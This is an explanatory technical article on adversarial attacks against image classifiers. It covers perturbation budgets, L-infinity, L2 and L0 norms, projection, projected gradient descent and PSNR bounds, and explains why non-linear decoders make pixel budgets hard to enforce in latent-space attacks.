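# Why non-linear decoders make perturbation budgets hard to enforce in adversarial attacks

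## What is a perturbation budget, and how is it enforced on pixels?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err. In the usual illustration, an image classifier (a network that assigns pictures to named classes) recognises a panda in a photograph. An attacker then adds a faint pattern to the photograph, and the classifier names something else, although the two pictures look the same to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early report of this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error, and found that the same pattern could also fool a second network trained on other images.

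A perturbation is the difference between the altered input x' and the original x, or δ = x' − x. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed size of δ. Most attacks change the pixels directly, and keeping them within budget takes a line or two of code. Other attacks change a compressed representation of the image, then use a neural network, the decoder, to turn it back into pixels. The budget is much harder to enforce for these attacks, partly because the decoder is non-linear, so equal changes to the representation can produce pixel changes of very different sizes.

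*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes work. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each value moves by only ε, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, changing each value by 1/255 (the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record) shifts the sum by about 5.9. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

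### The budget as part of a threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that these cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the whole model, while a black-box attacker has limited access or none. In a transfer attack, which is one kind of black-box attack, the attacker builds x' on a surrogate model they have and then tries it on an unseen victim model. Researchers score attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the target model errs.

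The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change an image. In general form, it requires D(x, x') ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original image x and the altered image x'. This assumes that a change this small does not alter the image's true class. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. A limit that is too loose has the same problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could get right.

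A budget also makes results comparable, because a success rate means little until the reader knows whether the attack kept to its budget. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is claimed to resist changes of L2 size up to 1.5, an attack on it has to stay below 1.5. An attack that exceeds the limit may still reveal something useful about the system, but it has not broken the defence, because the claim doesn't cover changes that large.

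Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits of this kind match real threats poorly. For example, someone trying to get malware past a filter does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. They defend the limits because they are precise, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too.

### Three measures of the same change

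Pixel values run here from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An 8-bit image has 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by eight levels. Three measures of δ are in common use:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L0 "norm" is the number of pixels that changed at all. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count where it was.)

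Suppose a grey image has four pixels, x = (0.50, 0.80, 0.01, 0.10), and we add the perturbation δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). The L-infinity norm of δ is 0.04, its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its L0 norm is 2. In a colour image every pixel has three values. The L-infinity and L2 norms are computed over all of them, but for L0, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its three values has changed.

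An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel as long as each changes only slightly, whereas an L0 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels to any colour. Croce and Hein show an example in which their attack changed 0.04% of the pixels and the changes were still plainly visible.

A budget in one norm cannot replace a budget in another. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. If every value changes by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly use for these images. Conversely, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half of its range, far more than 8/255.

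### Bringing a perturbation back inside

The set of all inputs within ε of the original is the epsilon ball. Despite the name it is round only for L2; for L-infinity it is a cube. When a perturbation is too large, the attacker replaces it with the nearest one that the budget allows. This is projection, and Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, define "nearest" by ordinary Euclidean distance whichever norm sets the budget. For the four-pixel example, with a budget in each norm that δ exceeds:

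| Norm | Size of δ | Budget | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.04 | ε = 0.03 | Clip every change to [−ε, ε] | (0.03, 0, −0.03, 0) |
| L2 | 0.05 | ε = 0.025 | Multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖2 | (0.015, 0, −0.02, 0) |
| L0 | 2 | k = 1 | Keep the k largest changes, set the rest to zero | (0, 0, −0.04, 0) |

Clipping δ to [−ε, ε] is the same as clipping every pixel of x' to [x − ε, x + ε]. This gives the nearest allowed point because squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and the attacker can minimize each term separately. For L2, the nearest point in the ball lies on the straight line back to the original image, so the attacker scales δ down if it is too long and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For L0, resetting a pixel to its original value adds the square of its change to the squared distance, so the attacker resets the pixels with the smallest changes.

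Every pixel value must also stay between 0 and 1. In the example, the third pixel starts at 0.01, so a change of −0.03 would take it to −0.02, below the allowed range. This is easy to handle with an L-infinity budget because the two limits combine into one interval per pixel, from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε), and the attacker clips to that interval. The third pixel therefore ends at 0, a change of −0.01.

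With L2, the usual shortcut is to rescale the perturbation and then clip the image to [0, 1]. The result obeys both limits, because clipping can only move a pixel closer to its original value. But it may not be the nearest image that obeys them. In the example, the shortcut gives (0.015, 0, −0.01, 0), which has length 0.018. The nearest valid choice is about (0.0229, 0, −0.01, 0), which uses the full budget of 0.025.

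For an L0 budget of k pixels, Croce and Hein clip each pixel to its valid range, then keep the k changes that most reduce the squared distance to the attacker's proposed image. The proposed change to the third pixel is 0.04, but the valid range allows only 0.01, so keeping the clipped change reduces the squared distance by 0.0016 − 0.0009 = 0.0007. The first pixel can keep its full change of 0.03, which reduces the squared distance by 0.0009. With k = 1, the projection therefore keeps the first pixel's change and resets the third pixel, although the third pixel's proposed change was larger.

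The L-infinity and L2 balls are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the ball stays inside it. Any perturbation outside a convex ball therefore has exactly one nearest point in the ball. The L0 ball is not convex. For example, the midpoint between a perturbation that changes only the first pixel and one that changes only the second changes both, which exceeds a budget of one pixel. Projecting onto a non-convex set is often very hard, but projecting onto the L0 ball only requires sorting the pixels by the size of their change and keeping the largest changes the budget allows. If two changes tie for the last place, either can be kept.

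### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack under a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It raises the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, so strictly speaking it ascends; the name comes from optimisation, where the usual task is to lower something. In the L-infinity form that Mądry and colleagues used, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point inside the ball around it.
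2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each value, the sign of the gradient tells whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project: clip every value to [x − ε, x + ε] and to [0, 1].
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained their network against attacks that took seven steps of two levels each, within a budget of eight levels. If a pixel value starts unperturbed at level 100 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. Although the network had trained on such attacks, its accuracy fell from 87.3% on unmodified images to 45.8% when the attacker took 20 steps.

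The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is a single step with α = ε. Maini and colleagues show that using only the sign of the gradient gives the best step when no value may change by more than α and the loss is roughly linear over that distance. For an L2 budget, the attacker instead scales the gradient to length α and then projects by rescaling the perturbation.

The same loop also works on data other than images. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) applies it to networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies it to sound, where the perturbation stays within an L2 limit after every iteration.

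Step 4 takes very little compute because the projection only compares each value with two numbers, while steps 2 and 3 need a forward and a backward pass through a whole network. The projection is also exact, so the attacker can stop after any round and have an image that obeys the budget. It has both advantages because the attacker adjusts the same pixels that the budget measures, with no function in between. Saving the result as an 8-bit file also keeps it within the budget if ε is a whole number of levels. For example, a value within eight levels of the original rounds to a level that is still within eight.

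PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a reliable estimate of robustness may take thousands of iterations. PGD still enforces the limit exactly, even when the search is poor.

### Budgets in current use

Published L-infinity budgets take only a few values. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers trained to resist attacks, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also has a CIFAR-10 track with an L2 budget of 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 models on these four tracks. On CIFAR-10, the models classified an average of 53.4% of images correctly under attack at 8/255, and 76.4% under the L2 budget. The two tracks list different models,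 but the gap is consistent with the L2 budget being tighter, as calculated above.

Other recent work on defences also uses 8/255 by default, including *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) and the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026). *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses the same budget for vision-language models, which take images and text together. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes twice that budget, 16/255, as common practice for transfer attacks. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tests a range of budgets against programs that detect AI-generated images.

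| Work | L-infinity budget ε | Steps | Sum of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 7 of 2/255 | 1.75 ε |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* | 8/255 | 20 or 100 of ε/10 | 2 ε or 10 ε |
| *Auto-ART* | 8/255 | 100 of 2/255 | over 20 ε |
| *Grounding-Driven Attack* | 8/255 | 100 of 1/255 | 12.5 ε |
| Wang and colleagues, untargeted attacks | 16/255 | 10 of 1.6/255 | 1 ε |
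| Demchenko and colleagues | 1/255 to 10/255 | 20 of ε/10 | 2 ε |

The last column gives the distance a pixel could travel if every step pushed it in the same direction without clipping. In most of these attacks, that distance is well over the budget, so the projection is needed to keep pixels within it. The exception is the untargeted setting of Wang and colleagues. Ten steps of 1.6/255 from the original image add up to exactly 16/255, so a plain sign-step attack could not exceed the budget even without a projection.

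### A floor for PSNR

The largest pixel change is the direct test of an L-infinity budget, but a paper may report only image-quality scores. One of these, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is enough to expose some violations. PSNR is a logarithmic measure, in decibels (dB), of the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes over all n values. With pixels between 0 and 1,

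PSNR = 10·log10(1/MSE), where MSE = (1/n)·Σ δi².

If no value changes by more than ε, then no squared change exceeds ε², and neither does their average. Hence MSE ≤ ε², and

PSNR ≥ 10·log10(1/ε²) = 20·log10(1/ε).

An image that keeps to a budget of 4/255 has a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB. The minimum is 30.1 dB for 8/255 and 24.05 dB for 16/255. An image with a lower PSNR has broken its budget. A mean PSNR below the minimum shows that at least one image in the set broke the budget, because the mean could not be that low if every image had kept to it. PSNR also gives a lower bound on the largest change. For example, a PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.1, and the largest change is at least as big as the root-mean-square, so some value must have moved by at least 25.5 levels.

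An image can have a high PSNR and still exceed an L-infinity budget. If an attacker changes a single value in a 224 by 224 colour image from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, the PSNR is 51.8 dB, well above every floor just given, but the L-infinity norm is 1, about sixteen times a budget of 16/255. PSNR does determine whether an image meets an L2 budget, because it is the L2 norm on another scale once the image size is known. An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, for example, corresponds to 40.9 dB. All of this assumes that the PSNR compares the attacked image with the original x at the same resolution, since a comparison with a processed version of x does not show whether the attack stayed within budget.

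### Encoders, decoders and latent codes

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E turns an image x into a shorter vector z = E(x), called the latent code, and the decoder D turns z back into an image D(z). Training brings D(E(x)) close to x, but the two usually still differ. The difference, D(E(x)) − x, is called the reconstruction error, and it exists even without an attack. The decoder range is the set of all images that D can produce, and an ordinary photograph may not be in it.

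Such pairs are easy to find because image generators contain them. Demchenko and colleagues explain that in a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, one network learns to remove noise from latent codes, and the decoder turns the cleaned code into an image. An attacker can take the encoder and decoder ready-made, start from z = E(x), and adjust z using the gradient of the classifier's loss, computed back through the decoder. The attacked image is x' = D(z), where z is the adjusted code.

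*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for optimising a decoder's latent code instead of the pixels directly. Attacks on pixels tend to produce fine, noise-like texture, which resizing or cropping can destroy and which often exploits quirks of the one surrogate model. A decoder trained on natural images tends to produce broad, smooth changes. In a frequency analysis of 100 attacked images, Shaar and colleagues found that their perturbations were far more concentrated in low frequencies than those of the pixel attacks they compared. They expect smooth changes to survive preprocessing better and to transfer better to unseen models, because different architectures share more of an image's coarse features than its fine ones. The latent code is also compact, so the optimiser has fewer variables to handle, but running the decoder at every step makes the attack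 slower overall.

An attack can involve a latent code and still use the easy projection. Demchenko and colleagues call one of their two attacks a "latent space attack" because it is meant to push the code E(x') far from E(x). But it still adjusts the pixel perturbation directly, so it can clip that perturbation to an L-infinity ball like any other PGD attack. The budget becomes hard to enforce when the attacker adjusts z itself and the decoder produces the image. The method of Shaar and colleagues does this, and it enforces its pixel budget of 16/255 only softly, through a penalty for exceeding it.

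## Why does a small latent step not guarantee a small change in the image?

An attacker can easily limit how far a latent code moves by clipping each latent value or rescaling the whole latent change. But the budget applies to the image the decoder produces from that code. Shaar and colleagues avoid clipping the code because the decoder is non-linear, so clipping in latent space has "no principled correspondence" to an L-infinity limit on pixels. They are right about clipping, but non-linearity only partly explains why it fails. A linear decoder also stretches some latent steps more than others, and clipping its codes fails too. However, this stretching is the same at every code, so the attacker can correct for it exactly.

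### What a linear decoder does to distances

A linear decoder has the form D(z) = Az + b, where z is the latent code, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed image. If the code changes by Δ, the image changes by AΔ. This change does not depend on z, so a given step has the same effect from any starting code.

The effect does depend on the direction of the step. The L2 length of AΔ lies between σ_min and σ_max times the length of Δ, where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of A. (The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions.) Take a decoder with two latent values and two pixels:

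D(z1, z2) = (0.5 + 0.03(z1 + z2), 0.5 + 0.01(z1 − z2))

A step of length 1 changes the image by 0.042 in L2 if it raises both latent values equally, but by only 0.014 if it raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

Now set an L-infinity budget of ε = 0.03 around the image (0.5, 0.5). The first pixel obeys it if z1 + z2 lies between −1 and 1, and the second if z1 − z2 lies between −3 and 3. The allowed latent set, meaning all the codes whose image is within budget, is therefore a tilted rectangle. Suppose that the attack proposes the code (2, 1):

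| Treatment of the code (2, 1) | Resulting code | Decoded image | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0.59, 0.51) | 0.09 |
| Clip each latent value to [−1, 1] | (1, 1) | (0.56, 0.50) | 0.06 |
| Clip each latent value to [−0.5, 0.5] | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.53, 0.50) | 0.03 |
| Project onto the allowed latent set | (1, 0) | (0.53, 0.51) | 0.03 |

Clipping to [−1, 1] leaves the image at twice the budget. Clipping to [−0.5, 0.5] always keeps the image within budget for this decoder, but it also rules out codes such as (2, −1), whose decoded image, (0.53, 0.53), is within budget.

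The projection in the last row is available for any linear decoder. With an L-infinity budget, each pixel value puts two linear inequalities on z, so the allowed set is convex. Requiring pixels to stay between 0 and 1 adds more linear inequalities and keeps the set convex. With an L2 budget, the allowed set is a solid ellipsoid, which is also convex. Finding the nearest allowed code is then a convex optimisation problem with one solution, which a standard solver can find. This takes far more computation than clipping pixels, since the budget alone gives 393,216 inequalities for a 256 by 256 colour image. But the matrix A never changes, so the attacker only has to change the limits for each new image.

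Some linear decoders preserve L2 length, so an attacker can keep the image change within an L2 budget by rescaling the latent step to fit that budget. Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023) note in *Geometric Autoencoders* that a linear autoencoder reduces to principal component analysis, a classical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In its usual form, this method's decoder has singular values all equal to 1, so a latent step of length 0.25 changes the image by exactly 0.25 in L2.

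### A stretch that depends on where the code is

Neural decoders alternate linear layers with simple non-linear functions. A common choice is max(0, u), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A decoder with one latent value, two pixels and one such function is enough to show the effect:

D(z) = (0.5 + 0.02z, 0.5 + 0.1·max(0, z − 1))

The first pixel brightens steadily as z rises. The second stays at 0.5 until z reaches 1, then brightens five times as fast as the first.

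| Start | Step | Change in the two pixels | L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 1 | (0.02, 0) | 0.02 |
| z = 1.5 | 1 | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| z = 0 | 2 | (0.04, 0.10) | 0.10 |

The first two rows have the same latent step, but one image changes five times as much as the other. The first and last rows have the same starting point, and doubling the step multiplies the change in the image by five. With a linear decoder, the change would only double.

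The allowed latent set changes size accordingly. With ε = 0.03, it runs from −1.5 to 1.3 when the original is the image at z = 0, but only from 1.2 to 1.8 when the original is the image at z = 1.5. A single limit on the latent step must be at most 0.3 to be safe in both places. Near z = 0, a step of 0.3 changes the image by 0.006, a fifth of the budget. A looser limit would allow larger changes there, but it would also allow steps that exceed the budget at z = 1.5.

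Ordinary training does little to prevent this unevenness. Nazari and colleagues explain that an encoder can enlarge one region of the latent space without making the reconstruction worse, as long as the decoder shrinks that region again. They trained an autoencoder to flatten points on the Earth's surface into a two-dimensional map. On the map, North and South America each looked larger than Eurasia and Africa combined. The decoder still restored the continents to their proper sizes, and the reconstruction loss was half that of a second autoencoder they trained to stretch evenly. So a low reconstruction loss is not evidence that equal latent steps have equal effects.

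### Allowed codes that lie apart

The allowed sets in that example are single intervals, so they are convex even though the decoder is not linear. A decoder that rises and falls can break them up. Take one latent value and one pixel, with

D(z) = 0.5 + 0.1·sin(πz)

If the original is x = 0.5 and the budget is ε = 0.03, the image is within budget when |sin(πz)| ≤ 0.3, so z must lie within about 0.097 of a whole number. The allowed latent values form short intervals around …, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, separated by gaps where the image exceeds the budget.

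The codes z = 0 and z = 1 both decode to exactly 0.5, the original image. Their average, z = 0.5, decodes to 0.6, a change of more than three times the budget. Shrinking a latent change can therefore increase the pixel change. An attacker who moves from z = 0 to z = 1 and then halves the move goes from no pixel change to the largest one this decoder can make. If the allowed set were convex and contained the starting code, shrinking an allowed change could never break the budget.

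Projection also becomes ambiguous. From z = 0.5, the nearest allowed codes, about 0.097 and 0.903, are equally close. The decoder's slope is zero at that point, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move to reduce the excess.

An allowed set can also be non-convex while staying in one piece. Consider two latent values and two pixels:

D(z1, z2) = (0.5 + 0.1z1, 0.5 + 0.1(z2 − z1²))

Around the image (0.5, 0.5), with ε = 0.03, the codes (0.3, 0.39) and (−0.3, 0.39) are both exactly at the limit. Their average, (0, 0.39), changes the second pixel by 0.039, which exceeds the budget by 30%. With a budget ten times smaller, the same construction exceeds it by only 3%. Smaller budgets make this kind of non-convexity milder, but they do not remove the separate pieces of the allowed set in the sine example, where codes near 0 and codes near 1 remain allowed however small ε is.

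The two examples show that an attacker cannot assume the allowed set is convex, so averaging, shrinking or using a standard solver is not guaranteed to give an image within budget. They don't show how common such shapes are in a trained decoder.

### The Jacobian, and the error it leaves

Over a very short step, a smooth decoder behaves much like a linear one. The matrix of this local linear decoder is the Jacobian, J(z). Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which pixel value i changes as latent value j increases. For a latent step Δ,

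D(z + Δ) = D(z) + J(z)Δ + R

where R, the Taylor remainder, is whatever the linear prediction misses. A linear decoder has J(z) = A everywhere and R = 0. In the example with max(0, z − 1), the Jacobian at z = 0 is the column (0.02, 0). It predicts that a step of 2 will change the image by 0.04 in L-infinity, but the true change is 0.10, because the Jacobian at 0 contains no information about the bend at 1.

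For a decoder without sharp bends, the remainder has a limit. If the Jacobian changes by at most M per unit of latent distance, then the length of R is at most M/2 times the square of the step length. Halving the step therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. The sine decoder has a slope of 0.1π, or about 0.314, at z = 0:

| Step from z = 0 | Change predicted by the Jacobian | True change |
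|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0157 | 0.0156 |
| 0.1 | 0.0314 | 0.0309 |
| 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.314 | 0 |

The prediction is too high in this table but was too low in the example with the bend, so the attacker cannot correct it with a fixed safety margin unless they know M.

The Jacobian is most useful for one small step of an attack, and less so for the whole run. Shaar and colleagues take 150 steps with Adam, an optimiser that typically moves each value by about its learning rate, which they set to 0.1. A latent value that kept moving in one direction could travel about 15 units in total. The attacker can recompute the Jacobian along the way, since the total change is exactly the step multiplied by the average of the Jacobians along the straight path:

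D(z + Δ) − D(z) = ∫₀¹ J(z + tΔ)Δ dt

For the step from 0 to 2 in the example with the bend, the Jacobian is (0.02, 0) over the first half of the path and (0.02, 0.1) over the second. Multiplying the average, (0.02, 0.05), by the step length of 2 gives the correct change, (0.04, 0.10). Decoding the end point and subtracting the original image takes much less computation than integrating the Jacobian along the path. The Jacobian can help to choose a step that will probably fit the budget, but checking that it does requires decoding the result.

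### Measuring latent steps by their effect on the image

The squared L2 length of JΔ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ. The matrix in the middle, G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z), is the pullback metric. It measures a small latent step by how much the step changes the image, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the Jacobian's singular values.

Nazari and colleagues draw this metric as an indicatrix, the set of latent steps that have length 1 under the decoder's linear approximation. One of their examples is the map (a, b) → (a², b²), whose Jacobian has 2a and 2b on the diagonal. At the point (1, 1), both directions stretch by 2, so the indicatrix is a circle of radius 0.5. At (2, 0.5), the stretches are 4 and 1, so the indicatrix is an ellipse that reaches 0.25 in one direction and 1 in the other. Scaling the ellipse by a small ε gives approximately the latent set allowed by an L2 budget of ε. With a linear decoder, the ellipse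 has the same shape and size at every code.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use the pullback metric to find paths through the latent space of an image generator. They point out that because the generator is non-linear, ordinary latent distances and directions do not reflect the relations between images. The metric corrects for this along a path. Measured with this metric, the lengths of many tiny steps add up to the distance the image travels.

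A perturbation budget limits the straight-line distance between the first image and the last, which can be shorter than the path between them. On the sine decoder, as z moves from 0 to 1, the pixel rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and returns to 0.5, so the image travels 0.2 but ends unchanged. The pullback length measures the distance travelled, so it is an upper bound on the L2 change. Keeping this length within the budget guarantees that the final image meets the budget, but it can also reject codes whose images meet it.

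### How uneven are trained decoders?

In *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025) studied how diffusion models memorise training images and measured how much several decoders, including one for Stable Diffusion, stretch small latent steps. Computing every singular value of such a Jacobian would take too long, so they estimated the 20 largest. They repeatedly multiplied random latent directions by J and then by Jᵀ, which turns them towards the directions that the decoder stretches most and doesn't require writing out the full matrix.

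They published the sum of the logarithms of these 20 values for each image instead of the values themselves. The sum varied considerably across ImageNet photographs, which they decoded with the Stable Diffusion decoder. With decoders they had trained themselves, it also varied across CIFAR-10 images but was nearly the same across the aligned faces of CelebA. The sum tended to be higher for images with more fine detail, with correlations of 0.64 on ImageNet and 0.72 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who tuned a latent limit on smooth images might therefore exceed the pixel budget on detailed ones. The size of that error is uncertain because the sum does not identify the largest stretch. It rises by the same amount whether all 20 values grow by 10% or one grows almost sevenfold.

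Singular values also depend on the scale of the latent code. Rao and colleagues, as is usual, multiply Stable Diffusion codes by 0.18215 before diffusion and divide by the same factor before decoding. A step of 0.1 in the scaled code is therefore a step of 0.55 in the code the decoder receives. The ratio between the largest and smallest singular values is easier to interpret because this scaling does not change it.

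Jeong, Jeon and Kim (2026) report such ratios in *RB-LDC*. They first whitened the codes, transforming them so that every latent direction varies equally and independently across images. They then averaged JᵀJ over many codes and compared its largest and smallest eigenvalues for small blocks of the latent grid. The square root of each eigenvalue ratio is a ratio of L2 stretches. VA-VAE in the table is another autoencoder for latent diffusion models.

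| Decoder | Latent values in the block | Eigenvalue ratio | Stretch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 4 (one grid position) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 16 (2 by 2 positions) | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| VA-VAE | 32 (one grid position) | 114.4 | 10.7 |
| VA-VAE | 128 (2 by 2 positions) | 408.5 | 20.2 |
| VA-VAE | 512 (4 by 4 positions) | 1,013.2 | 31.8 |

Within a 2 by 2 block, two latent steps of equal length can differ more than fourfold in how much they change the image produced by the Stable Diffusion decoder. These ratios probably understate the spread at any one code, because averaging over codes hides directions that are sensitive at some codes and insensitive at others, and a small block leaves out steps that involve the whole grid. The ratios measure only how unevenly the decoder responds to different directions. A linear decoder could have the same ratios, so they do not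 measure non-linearity by themselves.

Jeong and colleagues also tested how this unevenness affects images. They took latent codes that a diffusion model had predicted imperfectly for VA-VAE and removed an equal amount of squared latent error along either the most sensitive or the least sensitive directions. At the midpoint of the diffusion process, each correction removed 2.72% of that error. Correcting the most sensitive directions reduced the mean squared pixel error by 18.96%, while correcting the least sensitive directions reduced it by 0.33%.

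*Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (Wang, 2026) suggests that the direction of a latent error matters less for image decoders than for text decoders. Wang compared errors made by few-step image generators with random latent errors of the same length. Across four published image decoders, the generators' errors changed the pixels 0.85 to 1.94 times as much as the random ones, measured in L2. Text decoders were more sensitive to errors aimed at the boundary between two words, by factors of hundreds or more.

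The image result concerns errors that generators happen to make, and nobody chose those errors to be damaging. In the figures from Jeong and colleagues, the most sensitive direction in a 2 by 2 Stable Diffusion block has about 2.6 times the effect of a typical random step. For the largest VA-VAE block, the factor is 7.3. An attacker's steps are more likely than random ones to follow such directions. To find the latent gradient, the attacker multiplies the pixel gradient by Jᵀ, which scales each component by its singular value. Decoding the resulting step multiplies it by the same singular value again. With plain gradient steps, a direction with four times the stretch therefore gets sixteen times the weight in the image. (Adam rescales each latent value separately, which changes this weighting.)

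Two other works on image generation report similar sensitivity. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* argues against adding the same amount of noise everywhere in the latent space during training, because some regions are more sensitive than others. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) describes decoders with very large Jacobians along some directions, especially those that lead away from the codes of real images. Latent noise of 0.1 was enough to cause visible artefacts in these decoders.

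### Lipschitz constants and a more general bound

A Lipschitz constant replaces the changing Jacobian with a single number. The global constant L is the smallest number such that the distance between any two decoded images is at most L times the distance between their latent codes. A local constant gives the same kind of bound, but only for steps up to a certain length from one code. *Ensuring Topological Data-Structure Preservation under Autoencoder Compression due to Latent Space Regularization* (2023) defines the local constant as the largest ratio of output distance to latent distance within that radius, and warns that in general this ratio may have no upper limit.

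In the example with the bend, the global L-infinity constant is 0.1, while the local constant at z = 0 is 0.02 for steps shorter than 1. When ε = 0.03, the global constant allows a step of ε/L = 0.3 everywhere. That is the exact limit at z = 1.5, but at z = 0 a positive step can reach 1.3 without exceeding ε. The local constant is more accurate near its code, but the attacker has to find a new one for each code.

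Finding either constant for a deep decoder is difficult. *Sparsifying dimensionality reduction of PDE solution data with Bregman learning* (2024) notes that computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. If the functions between layers do not stretch distances, multiplying the layers' largest singular values gives an upper bound. This bound can be far too large, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Sampling Jacobians can underestimate the constant, because the sample may miss the largest one. Designers can instead build a decoder with a chosen constant, as *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) does.

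Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use a more flexible bound. They assume that an image generator g has a modulus of continuity ω, an increasing function with

‖g(z) − g(z')‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z'‖₂)

for every pair of codes. The Lipschitz case is ω(t) = Lt. A curved ω can follow a decoder more closely: the sine decoder can never change its pixel by more than 0.2, but its Lipschitz bound reaches 0.63 for a latent step of 2. The definition also allows ω(0) to be greater than zero, so it covers generators that jump between separate groups of images. The norm on the left can be any norm, including L-infinity. Reading the function backwards gives a safe latent distance, because a step no longer than ω⁻¹(ε) cannot break a budget of ε.

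Fawzi and colleagues wanted to prove something else, that every classifier is vulnerable when a smooth generator produces the data. They draw codes from a Gaussian distribution and let the classifier divide the latent space into classes in any way it likes. A theorem about Gaussian distributions shows that most codes must then lie near a boundary. If two classes have half the codes each, for instance, at least 95% of codes lie within a distance of 2 from the other class. The modulus ω turns this short latent distance into a limit on the image distance. If no class holds more than half of the distribution, the share of images whose label an attacker can change within an image distance η is at least

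1 − √(π/2)·exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2)

For a generator with Lipschitz constant L, setting η = 2L gives a share of about 83%.

Their experiments also show how loose a global smoothness bound can be. They trained a generator with 100 latent values on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For each classifier, they compared the bound with the smallest changes their attack found. The table gives the 25th percentile as a fraction of the typical length of a code or image.

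| Dataset and classifier | Latent change: bound, found | Image change within the generator's range: bound, found | Any image change: found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.016, 0.0061 | 0.36, 0.031 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.016, 0.0030 | 0.10, 0.0059 | 0.00020 |

For SVHN, the bound is 2.6 times the measured latent change, but about 12 times the measured image change. For CIFAR-10, it is about 5 times the latent change and 17 times the image change. Fawzi and colleagues attribute the looseness in image space to the smoothness assumption, which they call conservative. They had already relaxed the assumption by requiring ω to hold with high probability instead of for every pair of codes.

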